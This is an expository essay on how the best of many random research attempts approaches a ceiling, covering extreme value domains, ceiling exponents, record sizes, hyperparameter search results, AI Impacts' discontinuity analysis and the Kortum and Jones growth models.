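# Bounded improvement sizes and how the best of many draws approaches a ceiling

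## What a ceiling on improvement sizes means

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a set of observations. Engineers use it to estimate how high the waves around an oil platform might get, and economists use it to model research. Most of what researchers try turns out to be useless, but occasionally an attempt replaces the method in use. If each attempt is a random draw from a distribution of possible results, then the state of a technology is the best draw so far, and its progress follows the mathematics of largest values.

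*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) builds a theory of growth in which researchers sample possible production techniques, and the best ones found so far make up the technological frontier. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) reduces this to its simplest form. Every idea is a recipe whose productivity is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Most recipes are worthless, and only the best one counts. If F(x) is the probability that a single draw is at most x, then the probability that all K draws are at most x is F(x)^K, which gives the full distribution of the best draw so far.

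In AI, the draws would be things like new architectures, training recipes and ways of filtering data. The question is whether the distribution they come from has a ceiling, a finite value that no draw can exceed.

A ceiling has no effect on how often a new best turns up. Jones proves that after K draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K, up to a random factor. The proof needs only a continuous distribution, so it covers both the uniform distribution, which has a ceiling, and the normal, which has none. If the model holds, a ceiling can be detected only from how much each new best beats the previous one, not from how many new bests there are.

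An obvious weak point of the model is its fixed distribution, which seems to ignore that some technologies must precede others, as the telephone had to come before the smartphone. Jones answers that the set of all possible technologies, past and future, does not change, and that discoveries follow an order because old ideas are ingredients for new ones. That view is defensible for technology as a whole, but less so for a single research field over ten years. New knowledge may well shift the field's distribution upwards (Kortum's model can allow for this), so a ceiling that holds today need not hold later.

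### Level draws and step draws

A ceiling on draws can mean two quite different things, depending on what a draw is.

A bowling game is scored from 0 to 300, and a player's record is their best score so far. A player with a record of 290 can improve it by at most ten points. These scores are level draws, meaning that each attempt gives the finished performance of a method, so progress ends once the record reaches the ceiling.

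Suppose a firm never raises pay by more than 5% a year. Each draw is a percentage gain on the current salary, so it is a step draw. The ceiling limits each draw, but the salary can grow indefinitely, doubling every fourteen years and a little more at the maximum rise.

Suppose a technology starts at level A and successive improvements multiply it by (1 + s₁), (1 + s₂) and so on. If no s can exceed a cap s\*, then after n improvements the level is at most A(1 + s\*)ⁿ, which grows without limit as n increases. With a cap of 20%, a tenfold gain takes at least thirteen improvements. The level can still approach a ceiling if the improvements shrink quickly enough. Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, halving each time, never raise it by more than about 21% in total. A technology can also have both a cap on step size and a limit on its level, as when it improves in small steps towards a physical minimum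 of cost or energy.

The two readings are easy to confuse. In Kortum (1994), patented inventions are percentage improvements on the techniques in use, which suggests step draws, but inventions get harder to find as those techniques improve, which suggests level draws. Both can be true when levels follow a Pareto distribution, the heavy-tailed law that economists use for incomes and city sizes. When a Pareto draw beats the current best, the ratio between the two has the same distribution whatever the current best is. Successes therefore look like steps of the same typical size, and only the wait between them grows.

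This no longer holds if the levels have a ceiling. If the ceiling is 100, a success can improve on the best method by at most about 11% when that method is at 90, and by about 1% when it is at 99. With step draws, the largest possible percentage gain is the same at every level. Anyone who claims that AI improvements are bounded should therefore say whether the largest possible gain shrinks as the technology improves.

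### The three domains

A theorem from Fisher and Tippett (1928) and Gnedenko (1943) does for maxima what the central limit theorem does for averages. It concerns the best of n independent draws from the same distribution, shifted and rescaled by amounts that depend on n. If the distribution of this rescaled value approaches a fixed shape as n grows, that shape must belong to one of three families: Fréchet, Gumbel or Weibull. A distribution whose best draw leads to a given family is in that family's domain of attraction, or domain for short. The families differ in the shape parameter ξ, which is positive for Fréchet, zero for Gumbel and negative for Weibull.

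The Pareto distribution is the familiar example from the Fréchet domain. Its chance of exceeding x falls as a power of x, so doubling x divides that chance by the same number whatever the starting value. The distribution has no upper limit, and the best draw can be far larger than the second best.

The normal distribution, which adult heights roughly follow, and the exponential distribution both belong to the Gumbel domain. Neither has an upper limit, but their tails fall off so fast that the best draw grows slowly as the number of draws increases. With exponential draws, the best grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of draws, so going from a thousand draws to a million about doubles it.

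The uniform distribution is the simplest case in the Weibull domain. A passenger who arrives at random for a bus that runs every ten minutes waits between zero and ten minutes, and the longest of many such waits gets close to ten minutes without exceeding it. Every distribution in this domain has a ceiling, but they differ in how thinly the draws are spread just below it. The chance of landing within a small distance g of the ceiling falls like g^α, where α is the ceiling exponent and ξ = −1/α. The uniform distribution has α = 1. The value of α also determines how quickly the best draw approaches the ceiling.

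The theorem holds only under certain conditions, and a few distributions fit none of the families. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, give the standard example, a distribution with a tail so heavy that the chance of exceeding x falls only as 1/log x.

The name "Weibull" refers to two different distributions. The ordinary Weibull, which reliability engineers fit to the lifetimes of components, has no upper limit and lies in the Gumbel domain. It describes minima, such as the strength of the weakest link in a chain, and has a floor at zero. The Weibull law for maxima is its mirror image, with a ceiling instead of a floor, so Wadsworth and colleagues call it the Negative Weibull. When Jones draws ideas from a Weibull distribution, he means the ordinary, unbounded one, and a reader who assumes it has a ceiling will get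 the paper backwards.

A ceiling does not guarantee the Weibull domain either. Fraga Alves and Neves (2013), in *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain*, study distributions that have a finite limit but belong to the Gumbel domain. Their example is the Negative Fréchet, for which the chance of landing within g of the ceiling is exp(−g^(−β)), where β is a positive constant. With β = 1, the chance of landing within 0.1 of the ceiling is about 1 in 22,000, and the chance of landing within 0.05 is about 1 in 485 million. Under a uniform distribution, halving the distance only halves the chance. Draws near the ceiling are so rare that the best draw, suitably rescaled, has the same limiting distribution as the best draw from many unbounded distributions. A negative ξ implies a ceiling and a positive ξ rules one out, but a ξ of zero is possible with or without a ceiling.

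The domains describe the limit of endlessly many draws, so a ceiling may not matter in practice. For example, a Pareto distribution in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x falls in the Weibull domain if it is cut off at a million. But a thousand draws from the original distribution would all stay below the cutoff 999 times out of 1,000, so the ceiling would make almost no difference to a researcher with a thousand attempts.

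### A ceiling belongs to a metric

Accuracy on a test and the log-odds of that accuracy, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, rank any two systems in the same order. But accuracy cannot exceed 100%, while log-odds have no upper limit. They are about 2.2 at 90% accuracy, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, and each further tenfold cut in errors adds about 2.3.

The same draws can fall in any of the three domains, depending on the scale used to measure them. Suppose each attempt produces a system with some error rate, and the chance of an error rate below e shrinks in proportion to e^α as e approaches zero.

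- Scored by accuracy, these draws lie in the Weibull domain, with a ceiling at 100%.
- Scored by log-odds, they have an exponential tail and lie in the Gumbel domain.
- Scored by the average number of questions per mistake, which is 1/e, they follow a Pareto law and lie in the Fréchet domain.

How large an improvement looks between the same two systems depends on the scale, and which scale matters depends on what people want the system for. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a task of 100 independent steps about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it finishes about 90% of the time. Accuracy per step rises by less than one percentage point, but the completion rate, which matters to someone who needs the whole task done, rises by more than 50.

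Converting to log-odds removes the ceiling by moving it to infinity. Squaring a positive quantity preserves the ceiling, since x has a finite limit exactly when x² does. But squaring can still change whether an estimate implies a ceiling. Wadsworth and colleagues analysed weekly maxima of wave height in the North Sea, and then their squares, which are proportional to the drag force on a fixed structure. The estimated shape parameter for height was −0.12 (95% interval −0.17 to −0.06), which implies a ceiling. For height squared it was 0.11 (0.04 to 0.19), which implies none. Wadsworth and colleagues prove that, in the limit, a power transformation keeps any distribution in the Weibull or Gumbel domain in the same domain, so this contradiction comes from having a finite amount of data. They propose estimating the power along with the other parameters, so that the forecast includes uncertainty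 about the scale.

The claim that "AI progress has a ceiling" is incomplete without a specified metric, and evidence of a ceiling on one metric may not carry over to another.

### Discontinuities

Whether draws have a ceiling bears on an old dispute over whether AI's abilities could jump suddenly. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work), the research group AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that raises some metric substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect. Its size is the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain.

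AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, until a new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. By this definition, a field that stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once has no discontinuity. AI Impacts counts a discontinuity of more than ten years as substantial and one of more than a hundred as large.

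The size of a jump depends on which trend one extrapolates, which is a matter of judgement. AI Impacts normally assumes a straight line or an exponential. On that assumption, its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found eleven jumps of between ten and a hundred years in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876. With a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential, it found none above ten years. The choice of metric matters too. For AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 by a wide margin, AI Impacts checked the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse, and found no jump above ten years on any of them, though it had only two earlier years of results to set the trend.

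A discontinuity is a single advance, so a cap on the size of step draws would also limit how many years of progress one discontinuity can be worth. Suppose the largest possible step is 50%. If the trend is 30% growth a year, that step is worth about a year and a half of progress, and a ten-year jump would take a single improvement of nearly fourteenfold. If the trend is 2% a year, the same step is worth about twenty years. A cap therefore rules out large jumps only in fields that already move fast compared with it. AI has moved fast on many metrics, which is some reason to think that a cap, if one exists, would rule out large jumps there.

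The argument for a jump that AI Impacts labels "one algorithm" makes the opposite assumption. If intelligence is conceptually simple, researchers might find it in a handful of steps, perhaps one, and each would be huge. AI Impacts judged this argument weak because society has invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare. It said it would find the argument compelling given strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps. A low ceiling on step sizes would refute the argument. It would do much less to rule out another route to sudden change, in which AI systems speed up AI research and each improvement brings the next one sooner, because a cap on step size doesn't limit how many steps fit into a year. AI Impacts notes that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the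 last, although it could look much like one to people living through it.

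## How fast the best draw approaches the ceiling

A ceiling matters to a field only once the field's best method gets close to it. How soon that happens depends on the number of draws and on the ceiling exponent α, which measures how rare draws become just below the ceiling. For level draws, the gap between the best draw and the ceiling is the distance from the state of the art to the best possible method. For step draws, it is the distance from the largest single gain so far to the largest possible gain, and the technology can keep improving even as this gap closes.

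### The condition for the Weibull domain

Let T(g) be the chance that a single draw lands within g of the ceiling. A distribution belongs to the Weibull domain exactly when it has a finite ceiling and, for some α > 0 and every positive t, the ratio T(tg)/T(g) approaches t^α as g shrinks to zero, a property called regular variation. If α = 2, for instance, halving a small g cuts the chance to about a quarter.

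Gardes (2003) writes the condition in the equivalent form T(g) = g^α · L(1/g), where L is a slowly varying function, meaning that L(tx)/L(x) tends to 1 for any fixed t as x grows. Constants and logarithms vary slowly, but powers do not.

Suppose a fault escapes only if two independent checks both miss it, and each attempt at designing the pair gives each check a miss rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The combined miss rate is the product of the two, and it falls below g with probability g(1 + ln(1/g)). Halving g multiplies this probability by 0.56 when g starts at 0.01 and by 0.52 when g starts at one in a million. This multiplier approaches one half as g shrinks, so α = 1, and 1 + ln(1/g) is the slowly varying factor.

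Lo (2018), in *Weak Convergence (IIA)*, a monograph on extreme value theory, states the condition by giving distance from the ceiling as a function of probability. In the Weibull domain, the distance within which a single draw lands with probability u shrinks like u^(1/α) as u goes to 0, again up to a slowly varying factor. Setting u = 1/n gives the distance within which one draw in n lands on average. Lo proves that, as n grows, the probability that the gap of the best of n draws exceeds y times this distance tends to exp(−y^α).

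For the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the gap between the best of n draws and the ceiling is on the scale of 1/n. The best draw is more than y/n below 1 only if all n draws are, which has probability (1 − y/n)^n. This probability tends to e^(−y) as n grows.

Some changes of scale leave the exponent α unchanged. *Asymptotic laws for upper and strong record values in the extreme* (Lo and Ahsanullah, 2019) notes that taking logarithms of positive draws keeps a distribution in the Weibull domain with the same α. This is because the logarithm is nearly a straight line just below a positive ceiling. A scale that bends sharply at the ceiling does change α. For example, if a field reports the square root of its error rate, α is twice its value for the error rate itself.

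### The gap after n draws

After n draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/n. Jones's extreme value theorem makes this precise. Let p be the chance that the next draw beats the best one actually found. For p to be at least q, all n draws must have missed the top fraction q of the distribution, which has probability (1 − q)^n. With q = m/n this becomes (1 − m/n)^n, which tends to e^(−m) as n grows. So n times p converges in distribution to an exponential random variable with mean 1.

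The limit arrives quickly. The chance that np exceeds 1 is 0.366 at a hundred draws, against 0.368 in the limit.

To get the gap, one translates p back into a distance. Take a scale on which the lowest possible draw is 0, the ceiling is 1 and T(g) = g^α exactly, so that F(x) = 1 − (1 − x)^α. If the best draw lies at distance G from the ceiling, the chance of beating it is G^α. By the theorem, nG^α behaves like an exponential variable ε with mean 1, and therefore G is close to (ε/n)^(1/α). The average of ε^(1/α) is Γ(1 + 1/α), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The mean gap after n draws is therefore about

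Γ(1 + 1/α) · n^(−1/α).

The first factor lies between 0.88 and 1 whenever α is at least 1, so the size of the gap depends almost entirely on the power of n. For this distribution, the expected gap also has an exact formula, Γ(1 + 1/α) Γ(n + 1) / Γ(n + 1 + 1/α), which reduces to 1/(n + 1) at α = 1. *Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* (Meunier, Legheraba and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula in its analysis of random search.

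| Ceiling exponent α | Mean gap after 100 draws | After 10,000 draws | After 1,000,000 draws | Factor by which draws must grow to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.0009 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 1,024 |

The last column is 2^α. At α = 1, a field gets within 1% of its ceiling after about a hundred attempts. At α = 5, the average gap is 0.83 after one draw and 0.37 after a hundred, and reaching 0.01 takes about 6.5 billion draws.

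So a slowdown is poor evidence of being near a ceiling. At α = 5, going from 10,000 draws to 20,000 reduces the gap only from about 0.15 to 0.13. People in such a field would see years of work produce very little and might conclude that they had nearly reached the limit, even though about a seventh of the range remained.

The table shows averages, but a real field gets only one run of draws, and how much the gap varies between runs also depends on α. With α = 1 and a hundred draws, the gap falls between 0.001 and 0.023 in 80% of cases, a more than twentyfold range. With α = 5, where the ceiling is harder to reach, the range is 0.25 to 0.47, so the size of the gap is fairly predictable.

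Real distributions seldom follow such a simple form over the whole range. If T(g) is C·g^α near the ceiling for a constant C, the formula holds with Cn in place of n. A larger C means that a larger share of attempts land near the ceiling, which has the same effect as increasing the number of attempts in proportion. C doesn't change the exponent, so it doesn't change the factor by which n must grow to halve the gap.

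### Where the ceiling exponent comes from

A baker picks an oven temperature at random. Near the ideal temperature, the loss in quality grows roughly with the square of the temperature error, as happens near any smooth peak. Cutting the loss to a quarter therefore requires halving the error, which is half as likely by chance. The chance of a loss below g is then proportional to √g, so α = 1/2.

If the baker chooses ten things at random, including the baking time and the amounts of water, salt and yeast, a loaf close to perfect needs all ten to be close to ideal. The combinations within g of perfect fill a ten-dimensional ellipsoid whose width shrinks in proportion to √g in every direction, so its volume shrinks in proportion to (√g)^10 = g^5. In d dimensions the same argument gives α = d/2. With ten choices, α = 5, and the table shows that halving the gap then takes 32 times as many loaves.

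*Confidence intervals for the minimum of a function using extreme value statistics* (de Carvalho, 2011) reports that Laurens de Haan recommended this value in 1981 for estimating a function's minimum from the lowest of many sampled values. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) gives a proof that assumes a bounded search space and a function with three continuous derivatives, a single best point in the interior, and curvature in every direction there. The search must also have some chance of landing near that point. Under similar conditions, Meunier and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the mean gap that are both proportional to n^(−2/d), so the rate is exact up to a constant.

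The exponent α depends on how quality falls off near the best point and on whether that point lies on an edge of the search space. If quality falls in proportion to the distance from the best point, like the sides of a cone, then α = d. If the top is so flat that quality falls with the fourth power of the distance, then α = d/4. If the best point lies on one edge of the search space and quality is still rising there, the direction toward that edge counts double and α = (d + 1)/2.

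De Carvalho ran random search on standard two-dimensional test functions, a thousand times each, and reported the average of the best values found. In two dimensions, α = 1, so fifty times as many draws should divide the gap by fifty. When the number of draws rose from 10,000 to 500,000, the average gap fell from 0.0048 to 0.0001 on the Beale function and from 0.070 to 0.0015 on the Rosenbrock function, both close to the prediction.

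On the Griewank function, the average gap fell only from 0.239 to 0.033, a factor of about seven, which is what α = 2 would give. The function is a wide, shallow bowl covered in small dents, and the floors of the dents rise with the square of their distance from the centre. At a gap of 0.03 or more, many dents contain points good enough to count, and a smaller gap reduces both the number of usable dents and the usable area in each, so T(g) is proportional to g². Calculating these areas gives predicted gaps of 0.24 and 0.034, close to de Carvalho's measurements. The limiting value α = 1 applies only below a gap of about 0.007, where a single dent remains, and reaching that gap on his search area would take about 20 million draws.

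A field's progress therefore depends on the exponent that applies at its current distance from the ceiling. The limiting exponent can be quite different, and the field may never make enough attempts for it to matter.

#### Effective dimensions in neural networks

In high-dimensional problems, the best draw may approach the ceiling faster than the rule α = d/2 implies, because many dimensions may hardly matter. Lourie and colleagues tested this on hyperparameters, the settings that researchers fix before training a neural network, such as the learning rate. They trained 1,024 randomly chosen configurations of each of three models: a small language model, a language model adapted to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and an image classifier. Their theoretical distribution closely matched the best 44%, 57% and 34% of the scores respectively.

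The fitted distributions include an estimate of the effective number of hyperparameters, which serves as d. Lourie and colleagues varied seven settings in three image classifiers from different eras, AlexNet, ResNet18 and ConvNext Tiny, and estimated an effective number of two for each. For two versions of the sentence-judging model, they varied five settings and estimated one. These estimates make α about 1 for the image classifiers and about 1/2 for the sentence-judging model, whereas the nominal counts would have given 3.5 and 2.5. At α = 1/2, a hundred random configurations come extremely close to the best possible setting.

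The estimate stayed the same when the architecture changed, which suggests that it depends on the settings and not on the model. But Lourie and colleagues chose by eye the threshold beyond which their theory should hold. Some settings may also have their best value at an edge of the search range, since training for longer usually helps, and each such setting would count as two in the estimate. The bigger limitation is that these searches adjust a fixed design. A new architecture or training method isn't a point in a search space of seven settings, and nobody has shown that research ideas have an effective dimension as low as one or two. If researchers explore many directions that all matter, α could be much higher.

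#### Noise near the ceiling

Training the same configuration twice gives slightly different scores because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Lourie and colleagues took ResNet18 configurations at eight quality levels and retrained each of them 128 times. Apart from the worst configuration, the scores followed a normal distribution. The standard deviation was about 0.0012, or 0.12 percentage points of error, for all but the poorest configurations.

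Normal noise has no upper limit, so single runs can beat the average score of the best configuration, which is the ceiling on average performance. Given enough runs, the recorded best will pass that ceiling and keep rising. The noisy scores therefore belong to the Gumbel domain, even though the underlying averages belong to the Weibull domain. If someone trained one configuration a thousand times, the best run would beat the average by about 3.2 standard deviations, or 0.4 percentage points, with no improvement in the method. Once the true gap is smaller than that, new records in such a search mostly reflect luck.

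#### Searchers who learn

Random search keeps only the best point it finds. Meunier and colleagues prove that averaging the best few points gets closer to a smooth optimum than keeping the single best, once the number of points is large. They also describe methods that fit a model of the function to the points tried so far. On a function with m derivatives, such methods can reach a gap of order n^(−m/d), where random search gets n^(−2/d). With ten dimensions and m = 4, halving the gap takes these methods about six times as many trials, compared with 32 times as many for random search.

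Human researchers also learn from failed attempts, so a model of independent draws probably overstates how long they take to approach a ceiling, but this doesn't mean they can exceed it. Learning also makes the model harder to apply, because a well-chosen experiment may be worth thousands of random ones, so n is no longer a simple count of experiments.

### How much each record closes

Converting each draw u from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 into 1/(1 − u) gives draws from a Pareto distribution, which has no ceiling. The conversion never changes which of two numbers is larger, so records occur on the same draws in both sequences. An order-preserving conversion of the uniform can produce any continuous distribution, so the number and timing of records have the same probabilities for all of them.

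Among the first k draws, each is equally likely to be the best, so the k-th is a record with probability 1/k. The expected number of records among n draws is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or about ln n + 0.58. That is about 5.2 records in a hundred draws, 9.8 in ten thousand and 14.4 in a million. If a field makes the same number of attempts each year, its records will become rarer whether or not there is a ceiling.

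The sizes of the records do depend on the tail. Lo and Ahsanullah write the k-th record as F⁻¹(1 − e^(−S)), where F⁻¹ converts a probability back into a value and S is the sum of k independent exponential variables with mean 1. The chance that a fresh draw beats the k-th record is therefore e^(−S). Each new record adds an exponential variable to S, which multiplies this chance by a factor uniform between 0 and 1. The factor is uniform because a draw that beats the current best is equally likely to fall at any quantile above it.

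In the Weibull domain, the chance of beating the best is the gap to the power α, so each record multiplies the gap by U^(1/α), where U is uniform. The average of U^(1/α) is α/(α + 1). With α = 1, a record closes half the remaining gap on average. With α = 2 it closes a third, with α = 5 a sixth, and with α = 10 an eleventh. The fraction has the same distribution at every stage, whether the gap is large or tiny. (If T(g) follows a power law only near the ceiling, this holds only there.)

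This agrees with the formula for n draws. The logarithm of the gap falls by 1/α per record on average, and n draws produce about ln n records, so the gap shrinks roughly like e^(−(ln n)/α) = n^(−1/α). Individual paths vary considerably, however. Lo and Ahsanullah prove that, for large k, the logarithm of the gap after k records is approximately normal with mean −k/α and standard deviation √k/α, up to slowly varying factors. For α = 5 and ten records, a typical gap is about 0.14, with a one-standard-deviation range of 0.07 to 0.25.

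Shrinking steps between records don't prove that there is a ceiling, because unbounded distributions can produce them too. With exponential draws, each record beats the last by the same amount on average, but with normal draws the steps shrink. Lo and Ahsanullah show that the k-th record from a standard normal distribution is near √(2k), so the typical step falls by 28%, from about 0.30 between the fifth and sixth records to 0.22 between the tenth and eleventh. Over the same stretch, the average step in the Weibull domain falls by 97% if α = 1, by 60% if α = 5 and by 38% if α = 10.

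With α = 1, the steps between records shrink too fast to be mistaken for those of a normal distribution. With α = 10, they shrink at close to the normal rate, and they vary so much that ten records, which take about ten thousand draws, would seldom be enough to distinguish the two. So if research has a ceiling with a high exponent, the sizes of the steps between its records are a weak test of whether the ceiling exists. A researcher who has kept all the draws, including the failures, can estimate α from much more data.

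#### Ceilings that a draw can hit

In a continuous distribution, no draw lands exactly on the ceiling, so records continue forever but become less and less frequent. Lo and Ahsanullah note that if the ceiling itself has a positive probability, some draw eventually hits it and records stop.

A test with a fixed number of questions has a maximum score, and once someone reaches it, nobody can set a new record. A hundred-question exam has only 101 possible scores, so ties become common near the maximum and strict records occur less often than the 1/k rule predicts. A benchmark can therefore stop producing new records while the underlying ability, measured on a finer scale, continues to improve.

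### A ceiling in the Gumbel domain

For some distributions with a ceiling, the gap between the best of n draws and the ceiling shrinks more slowly than any negative power of n. Suppose the ceiling is 1 and the chance of exceeding x is exp(1 − 1/(1 − x)), for x between 0 and 1. This is a version of the Negative Fréchet distribution that Fraga Alves and Neves study, adjusted so that draws start at zero. The chance that a draw lands within g of the ceiling is T(g) = exp(1 − 1/g), so halving g multiplies that chance by exp(−1/g). This factor goes to zero as g shrinks, so no finite α fits and the distribution fails the condition for the Weibull domain.

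Jones's theorem still applies, because it needs no condition on the ceiling. The typical gap satisfies n·T(g) = 1, so g = 1/(1 + ln n). It is about 0.18 at 100 draws, 0.10 at 10,000 and 0.07 at a million. The mean gap is slightly smaller, about 0.17 at 100 draws and 0.094 at 10,000. Each halving of the gap takes more draws than the last. Starting from 100 draws, halving the gap takes a total of about 27,000 draws, and halving it again takes a total of about two billion.

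At a gap of g, the distribution looks like a member of the Weibull domain with exponent 1/g. This local exponent is about 5.6 at a gap of 0.18 and about 10 at 0.10. A Weibull-domain law could fit a few hundred draws quite well and give a finite exponent, but each later batch of data would raise the estimate.

In the Weibull domain, each record closes the same fraction of the remaining gap g on average. Here, each record adds an exponential amount with mean 1 to 1/g, so the gap after k records is roughly 1/(k + 1). The second record closes about a third of the remaining gap, and the tenth closes about a tenth.

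### When the number of draws keeps growing

Fields rarely make the same number of attempts every year. Suppose the total number of draws grows exponentially at rate r, so that n = e^(rt) after t years. The Weibull-domain formula then gives a mean gap proportional to e^(−rt/α), which shrinks exponentially at rate r/α. In Jones's growth model, where draws are Pareto and have no ceiling, the best draw rises at a rate equal to the growth rate of draws divided by the Pareto exponent.

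Halving the gap takes α doublings of the total number of draws. As long as the total doubles every year, the gap halves every year when α = 1 and every five years when α = 5. With α = 5, about 13% of the remaining gap closes each year.

If the field makes a constant number of attempts per year, n grows in proportion to time, and the gap shrinks like t^(−1/α). With α = 5, the gap shrinks by about 13% in the second year and by less than 2% in the eleventh.

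In the bounded Gumbel example, if the number of draws grows exponentially at rate r, the gap to the ceiling after t years is about 1/(1 + rt), so it shrinks more slowly than exponentially. If the total number of draws starts at one and doubles every year, the gap is about 0.13 after ten years and 0.07 after twenty. Each further halving of the gap takes about twice as many years as the one before.

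## Growth and sudden jumps under bounded and unbounded draws

Suppose the average attempt in each of three fields is worth 1. The first field draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2, the second from an exponential distribution, and the third from a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, where doubling a value divides the chance of exceeding it by about four. The table gives the expected best attempt in each field after 100 attempts and after 10,000.

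| Distribution of draws (mean 1) | Expected best of 100 | Expected best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with a ceiling at 2 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Exponential | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 8.9 | 89 |

Doing a hundred times as much research raises the average best draw by 1% with uniform draws, by almost 90% with exponential draws, and tenfold with Pareto draws. The best Pareto draw varies widely by chance, and the best of 100 falls between 3.3 and 15 in 80% of cases. With uniform draws, it falls between 1.95 and just under 2 in 80% of cases.

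Economists who model growth work on the reverse problem. They know roughly how research effort and productivity have grown, and ask what distribution of draws could connect the two.

### Steady growth from heavy tails

American research employment rose sixfold over four decades, while productivity growth and the yearly number of patents stayed roughly constant. Kortum built his theory to explain this. In most growth models of the time, inventions were proportional to the number of researchers, so the increase should have produced much faster growth.

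Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, describes an economy with a fixed set of product varieties. Researchers have ideas at a constant average rate. Each idea applies to a random variety, has a quality drawn from a fixed distribution, and earns a patent if it beats every earlier idea for that variety. The chance of this is inversely proportional to the number of past ideas for the variety, so the number of patents per year is R/μ, where R is current research and μ is the stock of past research per variety. If research grows at a rate n, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, and the economy settles at n patents a year per variety. With a million varieties and research growing at 4% a year, this gives 40,000 patents a year, about the number American inventors received in 1915, 1950 and 1985.

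This half of the argument works for any smooth distribution. The shape of the tail matters only in the step from patents to productivity. For a constant flow of patents to produce a constant growth rate, the average patent must improve on the previous best by the same percentage, however good that best already is.

Kortum proves that only the Pareto distribution has this property. Let P(x) be the chance that an idea exceeds quality x, on a scale where the worst idea has quality 1. If an idea beats a current best of x, the chance that it does so by a factor of at least y is P(xy)/P(x). This ratio must be the same for every x. At x = 1 it equals P(y), so the condition becomes P(xy) = P(x)·P(y), and only a power of x satisfies it.

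Productivity then grows at the growth rate of research divided by the Pareto exponent. Econometric estimates of how much productivity responds to research imply an exponent above 10, so 5% annual growth in research would add less than half a percent a year to productivity. Kortum finds that with such an exponent his model can match the share of income that goes to research, but industrial research then accounts for only 10–20% of observed productivity growth. The model still explains why patents and growth could stay constant together.

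The number of draws also has to keep rising for growth to continue. The teaching note *Innovation as a search process* shows that with a constant number of researchers, growth fades to zero even though the draws have no ceiling. Each success raises the best draw by an average of 1/(θ − 1), where θ is the exponent, whatever the current level. At θ = 5 the average increase is 25%, but successes become 32 times rarer each time the best draw doubles.

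### Steady growth from thin tails

Jones was uncomfortable assuming a Pareto distribution, since economists usually explain Pareto distributions as the outcome of growth. He also wanted to bring back the older observation that new ideas combine existing ones. His solution changes the number of draws. If each of N ingredients can go into a recipe or stay out, there are 2^N possible recipes. Twenty ingredients give about a million recipes, and forty give about a trillion.

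With exponential draws of mean 1, the expected best of those million recipes is 14.4, and that of the trillion is 28.3. Doubling the ingredients roughly doubles the best draw, because the best grows with the logarithm of the number of draws, and that logarithm is proportional to N. If researchers evaluate a number of ingredients that grows at a constant percentage rate, productivity grows at the same rate. With normal draws, it grows at half that rate.

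Not every thin-tailed distribution produces steady percentage growth. Jones gives an exact condition for it, which the normal, exponential and gamma distributions meet. Lognormal draws, whose logarithms follow a normal distribution, have too thick a tail, so growth in the best draw accelerates without limit. Gompertz draws, from a distribution that demographers use for lifespans, have so thin a tail that even 2^N draws raise the best only by a constant amount per year. Its percentage growth therefore falls towards zero, even though the draws have no ceiling.

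Kortum and Jones make opposite predictions about patents. Kortum assumes Pareto draws, so a typical improvement is a fixed percentage and steady growth needs a steady flow of improvements. In Jones's model, which has thin tails, the typical improvement shrinks in percentage terms, so steady growth needs ever more of them. The number of patents granted in the United States had reached 390,000 by 2019, including those granted to foreign inventors. Jones calculates that, on Kortum's assumptions, the rise in patents would imply an eightfold rise in the growth rate, which didn't happen.

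Changes in patent law could explain part of the increase, so Jones also looks at a count of breakthrough patents by Kelly and colleagues, who used the text of patents to find those that differed from earlier ones and resembled later ones. That count rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, though it was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980 and then rose sharply. Because no good measure of innovation exists, Jones concludes only that the evidence looks more consistent with thin tails. That caution seems right, because the flat stretch is what Kortum's version predicts, while the rise before and after it fits thin tails better.

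A more basic worry is whether anyone could evaluate a trillion recipes. Jones replies that people can reject bad combinations at a glance, much as chess grandmasters ignore nearly all legal moves, and that only the good ones take time. This is plausible for cooking and chess. In a field where it takes an expensive experiment to show that an idea is bad, the number of real draws would grow far more slowly than 2^N. With thin tails, the best draw would then also improve far more slowly.

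### What a ceiling does to both models

If the levels themselves have a ceiling at B and the current best is Z, all future growth can raise the level by at most a factor of B/Z, so the average growth rate must fall to zero however quickly research expands. Kortum's condition also fails, because P(xy) is zero when xy lies above the ceiling, while P(x) and P(y) may both be positive. Jones's condition covers only unbounded distributions.

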